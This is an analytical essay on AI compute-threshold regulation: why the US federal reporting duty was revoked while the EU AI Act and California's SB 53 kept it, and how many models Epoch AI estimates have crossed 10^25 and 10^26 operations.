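SB 53 also applies, but it doesn't require a public report about the model unless the developer releases it. A large frontier developer must still send OES its summaries of internal-use risk, and its framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. A smaller developer has almost nothing to file unless a critical safety incident occurs.

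*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the AI Act applies to models used only inside a company, and gives the legal arguments on both sides. The question matters because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and cites an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR that internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones.

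The case against coverage starts with Article 2. It applies the Act to providers that place an AI system on the market or "put it into service", which can include using it themselves. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise says that the duties for these models apply once the models are on the market. On a plain reading, a company that does not supply its model to anyone has not placed it on the market.

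Pistillo's best argument for coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model combined with software, tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Companies rarely use a model by itself for serious work. To write and test code, for example, a model needs access to files and computers, so an internal coding agent could bring its underlying model under the Act.

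Pistillo also considers the broader argument that a provider places a model on the market when it supplies the model for use in its own business. An EU regulation on deforestation contains a similar interpretation of commercial activity. But Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. There is also a practical argument for coverage, because if the Act covered internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose models, it would leave out the more dangerous ones.

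Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether the exception applies therefore depends heavily on what the model does. Writing much of the code for the company's next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. Summarising meetings is not essential, but sorting job applications could affect people's rights.

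The company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, partly because the EU's law on chemicals treats scientific research and product development differently. A model built only to study how neural networks work would probably qualify, but one that helps the company make better use of its chips probably would not. The company could answer that scientific research is a broader category under the EU's data-protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work.

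Where the model is used may matter even more. Pistillo points out that it is unclear how courts will interpret the Act's requirement that use take place "in the Union". If European staff use the model to build a product for sale, the Act probably applies. If only a research team in San Francisco uses it, the company has a much better argument that the Act does not apply, and could strengthen it by denying its European offices access.

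This problem has already arisen in practice. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) writes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July hack of Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

### Keeping a threshold without keeping the duty

SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold as the 2023 order, but it does not replace the federal rule because California did not adopt the duty to report training. Under the order, officials would have received private information about the start-up's model while there was still time to ask how the company was protecting it. The public receives a document under SB 53, but only when the model is finished.

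The EU does require early notice, at a tenth of the American compute threshold, and then imposes duties that continue throughout the model's life. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law. That is right for models on the market, but California's law may apply to a model used only inside an American laboratory when the EU's does not.

Complying with one rule does not generally satisfy another. SB 53 allows OES to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, but has no similar provision for European reports. A company that had to report the same incident in California and the EU would need to meet two definitions and two deadlines.

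The federal government can still learn about some models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in voluntary agreements on government evaluations, according to CSIS. If the start-up had not signed such an agreement, it could finish training its 1.2 × 10^26-operation model without telling any American authority, unless a reportable accident occurred.

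## Why was the duty dropped in Washington but kept in Brussels and Sacramento?

The federal duty rested on an executive order, and the next president, Donald Trump, had promised voters he would revoke it. The European and Californian rules are laws, and the legislatures that passed them have not repealed them. This explains how the federal duty ended, but not why Trump and his party opposed it. Neither Executive Order 14148, which ended the duty, nor the AI order issued three days later mentions computing power or 10^26 operations.

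There are five plausible explanations, though none fits every case: the legal form of each rule, the change of party in the White House, doubts about the Defense Production Act, how demanding the duties triggered by the compute threshold are, and the companies' position.

### Revoking an order, repealing a law

Trump ended the duty by revoking Biden's 2023 AI order along with 77 of his other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14148, lists the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The revocation immediately halted the requirements for developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*.

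Regulations take longer to remove than executive orders, and Trump's second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allowed for the delay. It directed agencies to look for conflicting actions taken under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind them. Where an agency could not finish this at once, it had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had completed its reporting rule in time, the duty might have lasted a little longer, but probably not much, because the rule was meant to carry out the 2023 order and so would have been an obvious target for the review.

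Abolishing the European presumption would take a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. Repealing SB 53 would ordinarily take a majority in both houses of California's legislature and the governor's signature. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws and failed. That December, Trump set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

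But the ease of revoking an order is not a reason to revoke it. In 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic, and Biden let that order stand. When Trump revoked many of Biden's orders on 20 January 2025, he kept one on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed earlier that month, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Both surviving orders were as easy to revoke as the one that contained the reporting duty.

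The need to pass new legislation cannot be the only reason the EU kept its compute threshold. When EU lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus in 2026, they delayed other parts of the AI Act but left the threshold unchanged.

### A promise to repeal

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Trump was soon telling campaign audiences that he would scrap it (Fortune, 2024). Party delegates adopted a Republican platform containing the promise on 15 July 2024 (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). According to the platform, the order hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

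Both complaints reappeared in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and "onerous and unnecessary government control", and presented the revocation as a promise kept. Trump's second order added that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, Trump formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a White House letter that gave no reason for it.

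The ideological complaint has nothing to do with the reporting duty. The 2023 order ran to more than a hundred pages and dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects. The reporting duty, in Section 4.2, covered training runs, security and tests for dangerous abilities. The complaint about burden is more relevant, but it is hard to accept for this part of the order, because BIS had estimated that its proposed rule would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, most of them presumably very rich.

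Trump revoked the whole order, so the duty could have been dropped for reasons that had little to do with it. But some Republicans had objected specifically to section 4.2. In December 2023, Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had criticised Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, partly because he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. A month later, lawmakers, conservative activists and technology lobbyists were attacking the reporting requirement just before its first deadlines, according to a Politico story excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

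Party explains less of what happened elsewhere. Democrats controlled California's legislature and governorship throughout, yet a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after eight Democratic members of Congress had asked him to. In the EU, the 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president and no incoming majority had promised to repeal the Act. By 2026, Republicans were sponsoring a federal bill that included the 10^26 threshold, while the Trump administration was intervening in the release of individual models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes those interventions as a de facto licensing regime.

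Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the partisanship on Biden's decision to act alone. He argues in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that this "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". This is plausible, but there was little momentum, since by March 2024 Congress was considering 28 bills on AI and had passed none of them.

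### Was the Defense Production Act the wrong law?

The most developed objection was to the president's legal authority to impose the duty. *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a House Oversight Committee hearing that March, contains most of the arguments. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that the Act gives presidents extraordinary powers for wars and emergencies. She argued that if AI is an emergency, it is a permanent one, so the powers would never expire. The month before, twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that the Act lets the government promote production, not act as a gatekeeper for a new technology.

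Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, gave the most precise version of this objection. Chilson said the Defense Production Act exists to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Chilson argued that the United States led the world in AI, that nothing threatened its supply, and that reporting would not increase it. Chilson also objected that a president may not use an old statute to act before Congress does on a subject it is debating.

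Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, answered that Congress's failure to act had left a vacuum for the president to fill. He noted that the current Congress had enacted only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also said that the administration had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted. These are decent political answers, but they do not address the legal objection, because inaction by Congress does not expand the powers a statute grants.

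The statute's wording provides a better answer, because it lets the president collect information both to enforce the Act and "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". A government can study an industry before there is a shortage, and might want to do so to see one coming. Chilson's points about supply would be strong against an order telling companies what to produce, but they are weaker against a power to ask questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Act among the "particularly promising" existing powers for overseeing advanced models, though it adds that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

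*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, makes the fullest case against Biden's use of the Act. Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, concedes that the information-gathering clause is broad but argues that it must serve the Act's purpose of making critical goods and services available for national defence. Past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible needs. Truman and Eisenhower gave priority to defence contracts during the Korean War, and Trump had companies make ventilators during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and in Mehra's view the order rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and bias.

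Much of that last criticism addresses the wrong part of the order. The passages Mehra quotes about fraud, discrimination and displaced workers come from the order's general statements of purpose. Section 4.2 concerned weapons, hacking, loss of control and the theft of models, which are much closer to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence also includes critical infrastructure, which can be computer-based.

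Mehra also thought the order might fail under the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plants. Mehra acknowledged that courts had applied the doctrine to agency regulations rather than presidential orders, and had no figure for the cost of compliance. BIS estimated a low burden, so the argument that the order was of great economic importance looks weak.

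Mehra criticised the disclosure duty but thought a redrafted version could be lawful. According to the brief, a president could require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order had a concrete connection to defence, identified specific threats and tied its demands to tangible needs. The requirement for a connection, or "nexus", comes from a federal appeals court decision about an order issued by President Clinton.

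Other objections were about what the government would do with the reports. Mace cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the information would amount to a target list for foreign hackers, and pointed out that someone had hacked the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. This is a serious risk for any central collection of secrets, including the European one. But some of the criticism overstated the duty. Mace spoke of companies sharing their secrets "on a daily basis", when the order required ongoing reports and BIS later proposed quarterly ones. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, but Section 4.2 required only the results of tests.

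Opponents were still objecting in October 2024, when the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw its proposed rule as an abuse of the Act and a threat to confidential business information. But no court ruled on whether this use of the Act was lawful before Trump revoked the order, and he did not mention the Act when he did so.

In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The legal publication Lawfare judged that he probably had in mind Title I, which lets the government compel companies to give its orders priority, whereas Biden had used the information-gathering power in Title VII. Lawfare called this "an enormous escalation". If the Trump administration had dropped the reporting duty because of legal doubts, it would have been unlikely to threaten to use the stronger power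 a year later. The legal dispute over the duty gave opponents a respectable argument, but it probably wasn't the reason the duty was dropped.

The legislatures of the European Union and California wrote new laws about AI, so their reporting duties did not have to rest on an older statute, as the US duty did on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### How Europe arrived at a compute tier

The EU came close to having no binding duties on model developers. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add such rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still going through the legislature. By the autumn of 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were discussing a tiered approach, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

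France, Germany and Italy resisted. In a joint paper that November, they proposed that the law should regulate applications of AI, and that developers of foundation models should follow mandatory codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic information about each model and would face no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, start-ups they hoped could compete with American companies, and both start-ups argued against binding rules for models. CSIS confirms that member-state governments were reluctant to put obligations on developers "from the outset".

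The Parliament wanted binding duties. Negotiators lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December. President Macron of France criticised the result within days, but ambassadors from all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024.

Each side got something it wanted from the deal. The Parliament got binding duties enforced by fines. For the reluctant governments, the heaviest duties were confined to the largest models, and open-source models were treated more lightly. Their codes of conduct survived in a weaker form, as the voluntary Code of Practice.

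A compute tier suited this kind of bargain because it limited the number of companies affected without naming any. But the three governments may not have got the threshold they wanted, because a late change lowered it from 10^26 and widened the tier.

This history suggests that legal form affects who has a stake in keeping a rule, as well as how hard the rule is to repeal. The Act's supporters had to win over European opponents before it could pass, so those opponents shaped it and then voted for it. The 2023 order was quicker to make, but American opponents had no vote on it and got nothing in exchange for accepting it, so half the political system had no stake in keeping it.

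### The same number with different duties

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in California, where the same senator proposed SB 1047 and SB 53, the same governor decided on both, and both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred the release of unreasonably dangerous ones, but signed SB 53, which mainly requires transparency.

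Critics of the first bill attacked what it required of developers. In February 2024, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, published *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. The bill, then new, would have required developers either to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that a model would not be dangerous, or to follow a nine-step regime. ITIF thought nobody could know in advance whether a model would be dangerous. It also found the bill's alternative test, for models that used less compute and had similar abilities, "largely unintelligible", but it did not object to the figure of 10^26.

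Although ITIF opposed SB 1047, it praised the Commerce Department's "commendable work" under the 2023 order, which Trump later revoked. It was praising the new AI Safety Institute and the search for common standards, not the reporting duty.

SB 53 won over some natural opponents of regulation. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, calls the law a better first step than its "heavy-handed" predecessor. It praises the law for choosing disclosure over approvals and technical requirements, and says the compute and revenue thresholds give it a clear and narrow scope, at least for now. It also notes that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among those who had recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations.

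Other states followed a similar course. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned deploying models that posed too high a risk, but the final text does not include the ban. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

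The weight of the duties explains much of what happened in the states, though Illinois is an exception because it passed a law requiring outside audits. It does not explain what happened to the 2023 federal order or the EU rules. The order asked only for confidential reports and let companies train and release whatever they liked, yet it was the one that was dropped. The EU's duties are heavier than SB 53's and carry far larger fines, and they are still in force.

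In California, the circumstances changed as well as the duties. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto recommended transparency in June 2025. By then most large developers had published their own safety frameworks. The federal duty had also ended, which made it harder to argue that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

### What the companies wanted

In 2023 OpenAI was calling for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS. Licensing would have been much stricter than anything in the three rules. That July, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency.

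Binding rules met more opposition. By January 2024 industry lobbyists were opposing the federal reporting duty. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz then lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom objected for a different reason: the bill, they argued, focused on extreme and hypothetical risks and neglected present harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism" and said it was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills. The magazine is hostile to the industry, and its reporter suspects that campaign donations played a part but could not establish the amounts after hours of trying.

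AI companies disagreed about the California bills. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047, as amended, probably outweighed its costs. In summer 2025 it published its own proposal for a transparency law covering only the largest developers, and in September it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also opposed SB 53. It subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on SB 53, for all documents about the bill or its possible effects on OpenAI. OpenAI also asked Governor Newsom to treat the company as compliant with California's requirements because it had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

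Lobbying did change SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after pressure from the technology industry. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In a similar dispute over Europe's Code of Practice, companies objected that outside evaluations went beyond the AI Act. The Code kept them, but with exceptions for models similar to ones already considered safe and for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

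The companies' influence is clearer in the duties than in the thresholds. They helped defeat the strictest bill and trim the next one. They could not stop SB 53, even though its opponents included OpenAI, one of the most powerful a state AI bill can face.

It is harder to establish what role the few companies required to report played in the federal repeal. The Washington Times (2025) reported that industry praised the revocation, and quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who was glad to see the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for. ("Decels" are people who want to slow AI down.) This is weak evidence that those companies had asked for repeal. They had promised to do some of the same things voluntarily.

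### Five explanations and four cases

| | 2023 order | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Revoked | In force | Vetoed | In force |
| Legal form | Presidential order | EU regulation | State bill | State statute |
| New leader had promised repeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Authority came from an older law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties | Light, mostly confidential | Heavy | Heavy | Light, with more for large developers |
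| Companies | Lobbyists opposed the reporting duty | Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued against binding rules | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic gave qualified support | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic endorsed |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes, especially when some of the causes occur together. The 2023 order was the only presidential order, the only rule whose opponent won power after promising repeal, and the only one based on an older statute. This table does not show which of these three differences mattered most. In California, the duties and the companies' positions changed together, and the lighter duties presumably explain some of the change in position.

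Biden left Trump's meat-processing order in place, so a change of party does not end every order based on the Defense Production Act. Hegseth's threat makes it unlikely that legal doubts led the administration to drop the duty. The best guess from this limited evidence is that Trump dropped it because of his campaign promise, and could do so because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute. A better test would come if Congress passed a statute with a compute threshold and a president who opposed it then took office.

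The cases are not independent either. CSIS describes a "coevolution" of the American and European rules, with the same people involved in both. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, campaigned for SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report Newsom had commissioned. Many of the same civil society organisations took part in both places, some funded by the same philanthropies, and largely the same few companies lobbied all three governments.

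CSIS also argues that the 2023 order, not European law, was the starting point, and that its compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators and remains the reference for most American state bills. The dates fit this account well, since the Council's paper with the same 10^26 figure came four weeks after Biden signed the order. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, now advises the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament, so this is partly a view from inside European politics. The account shows contact better than it measures influence, and it does not explain why the EU then chose a different number. But Europe and California took the idea from Washington, which undermines any explanation that has them accepting an idea Washington had rejected.

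### Was the threshold ever the reason?

Nothing in the published record suggests that Trump revoked the order because of the 10^26 threshold. The complaints in the fact sheet are about government control and burdensome requirements. At the 2024 hearing, neither Mace nor any of the four witnesses mentioned the threshold in their opening statements. Chilson did object to the order's coverage, but on the grounds that its general definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include ordinary software. Because the threshold exempted almost everyone, it presumably worried critics less than the rest of the order did.

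Mehra and Newsom both attacked the use of compute. Mehra objected to "artificial computing thresholds" that would slow American developers in a race with China, though the brief spends far more space on the president's authority. Newsom made his criticism when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed SB 53.

When the White House turned against SB 53 in late 2025, it again complained about the duties. The New Republic reported that a draft order called the act a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The administration's silence on the threshold is weak evidence that it accepted the number, especially because it explained itself so briefly, and officials may have had objections they never published. But Wiener, who first used 10^26 while it was the federal standard, kept it in SB 53 after the executive order that set it was revoked and there was no federal definition left to match.

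## How many models have crossed each threshold?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models. It estimates that three of them took more than 10^26 operations to train: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. More than thirty models have passed 10^25. Both counts are probably too low, because Epoch has no estimates for most of the leading models of 2026.

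| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order | 1 (GPT-4) | 0 |
| 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked it | About 21 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2, one of them speculative |
| August 2026 | 36 or more | 3 |

The mid-2025 figures come from a list of 33 models that Epoch AI judged to have reached 10^25 FLOP. The two earlier counts come from sorting that list by release date. The January 2025 count leaves out OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because they came out later, though Epoch dates them to December 2024. The August 2026 count adds Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which have estimates above 10^25 FLOP in a newer Epoch table.

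GPT-4 was the first model over the EU threshold, in March 2023. By the time EU negotiators reached their deal that December, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection had announced three more. Inflection reported using 1.0 × 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2. The presumption applies only above 10^25, so that model may be exactly at the threshold rather than over it.

Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order, and GPT-4.5 followed ten days later. So no model released while the order was in force is known to have passed its general threshold. But the reporting duty also covered training in progress, and Epoch cites Grok 3 as an example of a training run lasting about 100 days. xAI must have done much of that training under the order, and OpenAI probably did the same with GPT-4.5. It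 is not publicly known whether either company told the Commerce Department.

### Estimating what companies don't disclose

When a company publishes its training compute, Epoch uses that figure. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from the number of parameters and training tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch counts only the active ones.

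If the size of the model is secret but the hardware is known, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the speed of each chip. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip, which is rated at 125 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chip ran at 30 per cent of that speed, training took 8.1 × 10^21 operations. The 30 per cent is the least certain figure, since large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the rated speed.

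For some models, Epoch has had to estimate training compute from benchmark scores alone. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. It then uses the median across benchmarks as its estimate. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the EU threshold.

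Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra inference compute to score higher. It listed o1 without a compute estimate because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips to do so. The evidence for video models is even weaker. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 operations for its Movie Gen, and users preferred the results from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, so Epoch inferred that those two had used more.

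Each entry in the database has a confidence label, which stands for a 90 per cent interval:

| Label | The true figure should be within a factor of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Likely | 10 | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 |

Taken literally, these intervals mean that none of the three models is certain to have passed 10^26 operations. Grok 3 could be as low as 3.5 × 10^25, and Grok 4 as low as 1.6 × 10^25. The intervals are probably too wide, because the label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and data), and the compute figure may be more certain than the others. Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. That is close to the roughly $520 million that 5 × 10^26 operations would cost at Clark's rental prices, though the two estimates may share assumptions.

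Epoch's estimates change. In mid-2025 it estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American thresholds, but its estimate is now 3.8 × 10^26. Epoch first gave Claude Opus 4 a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, within a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but its newer table has no figure for the model.

Epoch AI's estimates also differ slightly from the legal totals, because Epoch normally records fine-tuning separately, while the EU and California include it. This difference could determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, reaches the EU threshold. Epoch estimates that it used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 per cent below the threshold, so another 3 × 10^23 of post-training would be enough to reach it. The estimate has a margin of error of a factor of ten, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the model has reached the threshold.

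### Why other counts range from 12 to more than 30

In May 2026, CSIS read Epoch's database as showing three models above 10^26 and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26, for a total of about 18 above 10^25. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a trade brief, reported that Epoch's count above 10^25 rose from 12 on 20 April to more than 30 on 2 May, but could not explain the increase.

The most likely explanation for the lower CSIS figure is that it includes only models with a numerical estimate. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list never had one: o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The newer table also has no estimates for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which all had them before. Removing these 13 and adding the three newer models gives 23, and a few more missing estimates would account for the rest of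 the gap. New releases can't explain the difference, because Epoch's list contains nothing later than mid-2025, so a count of more than 30 was already about a year old.

The figure of 12 is harder to trace. The 33 models came from 12 developers, so someone may have counted companies instead of models, but this is a guess. The brief is not a strong source in any case. It puts growth in training compute at 44-fold a year since 2023, whereas Epoch AI's own summary gives about fivefold a year since 2020.

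A blank in Epoch's table means that nobody outside the company knows the figure, not that the figure is low. CSIS may therefore have undercounted when it reasoned that SB 53 would in practice cover only the three models listed as above 10^26, and so only xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic has no model among the three, yet it publishes a compliance framework that follows SB 53's wording closely. It may be acting out of caution, or it may know that it has passed 10^26.

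Epoch's count of 33 models isn't the number of models with duties in the EU either. The Act applies only to models on the EU market, and Meta was still training one of the 33, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch listed it. Epoch also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The estimate is speculative, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. Epoch still thinks training GPT-4.5 "very likely" took more.

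Each earlier version of GPT used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead focused on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

Other companies also stayed below 10^26. Epoch found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25. Developers rarely confirm such figures, but Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (message reproduced in Willison, 2025). The short list of models above 10^26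 was therefore probably close to accurate for most of 2025.

The count for 2026 is probably incomplete. Epoch's August table has no compute figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September its largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a model more than a year old. Epoch had expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute.

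Indirect evidence suggests that the largest training runs have used well over 10^26 operations. In December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month (Lee 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That is over 4 × 10^26 operations a month, enough to pass the American thresholds in about a week. Leading developers could also afford such a run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, and at Clark's prices a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 1 per cent of that. It would be surprising if the leading developers had all stayed below the thresholds.

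### Biological models

A released model did cross the 2023 order's lower threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, while the order was in force. ESM3, a protein model that the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train by its developer's account, ten times the threshold. Its 98 billion parameters also met the order's size requirement, which many biological models would not have met.

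Whether EvolutionaryScale reported anything is not public, and the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would not have covered its model.

By 2024, Epoch AI had found 81 AI models trained with more than 10^23 operations, most of them language models, and by May 2025 it knew of at least 324. These counts roughly indicate how many models might meet the compute part of the EU's test for general-purpose models. Epoch found no biological model above 10^25, so none is known to have come near the general thresholds.

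### A forecast of 30 models by 2027

In May 2025 Epoch tried to predict how quickly the list above 10^26 would grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also gave two less likely scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
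| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, very expensive or otherwise important) growing by 18 per cent a year. Epoch assumes that compute is spread among the models in roughly the same way as it has been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below, and counts how many exceed each threshold. The forecast rises so steeply because a fixed threshold starts near the top of this distribution and ends up near the middle.

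The count leaves out models their developers never announce. Models that one developer post-trains from the same base model count as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are counted once. Epoch warned that nobody yet knew how spending on inference would affect spending on training.

So far the forecast looks much too high. It predicted 10 models above 10^26 operations at the start of 2026, but Epoch had estimates above that level for only three. It still had three in August, fewer than even the conservative scenario predicts by 2027. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5 and its contemporaries used less compute than the trend implied. The rest may be a measurement problem. If the largest training run had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Either no developer trained a model that large, or one did and didn't disclose the figure.

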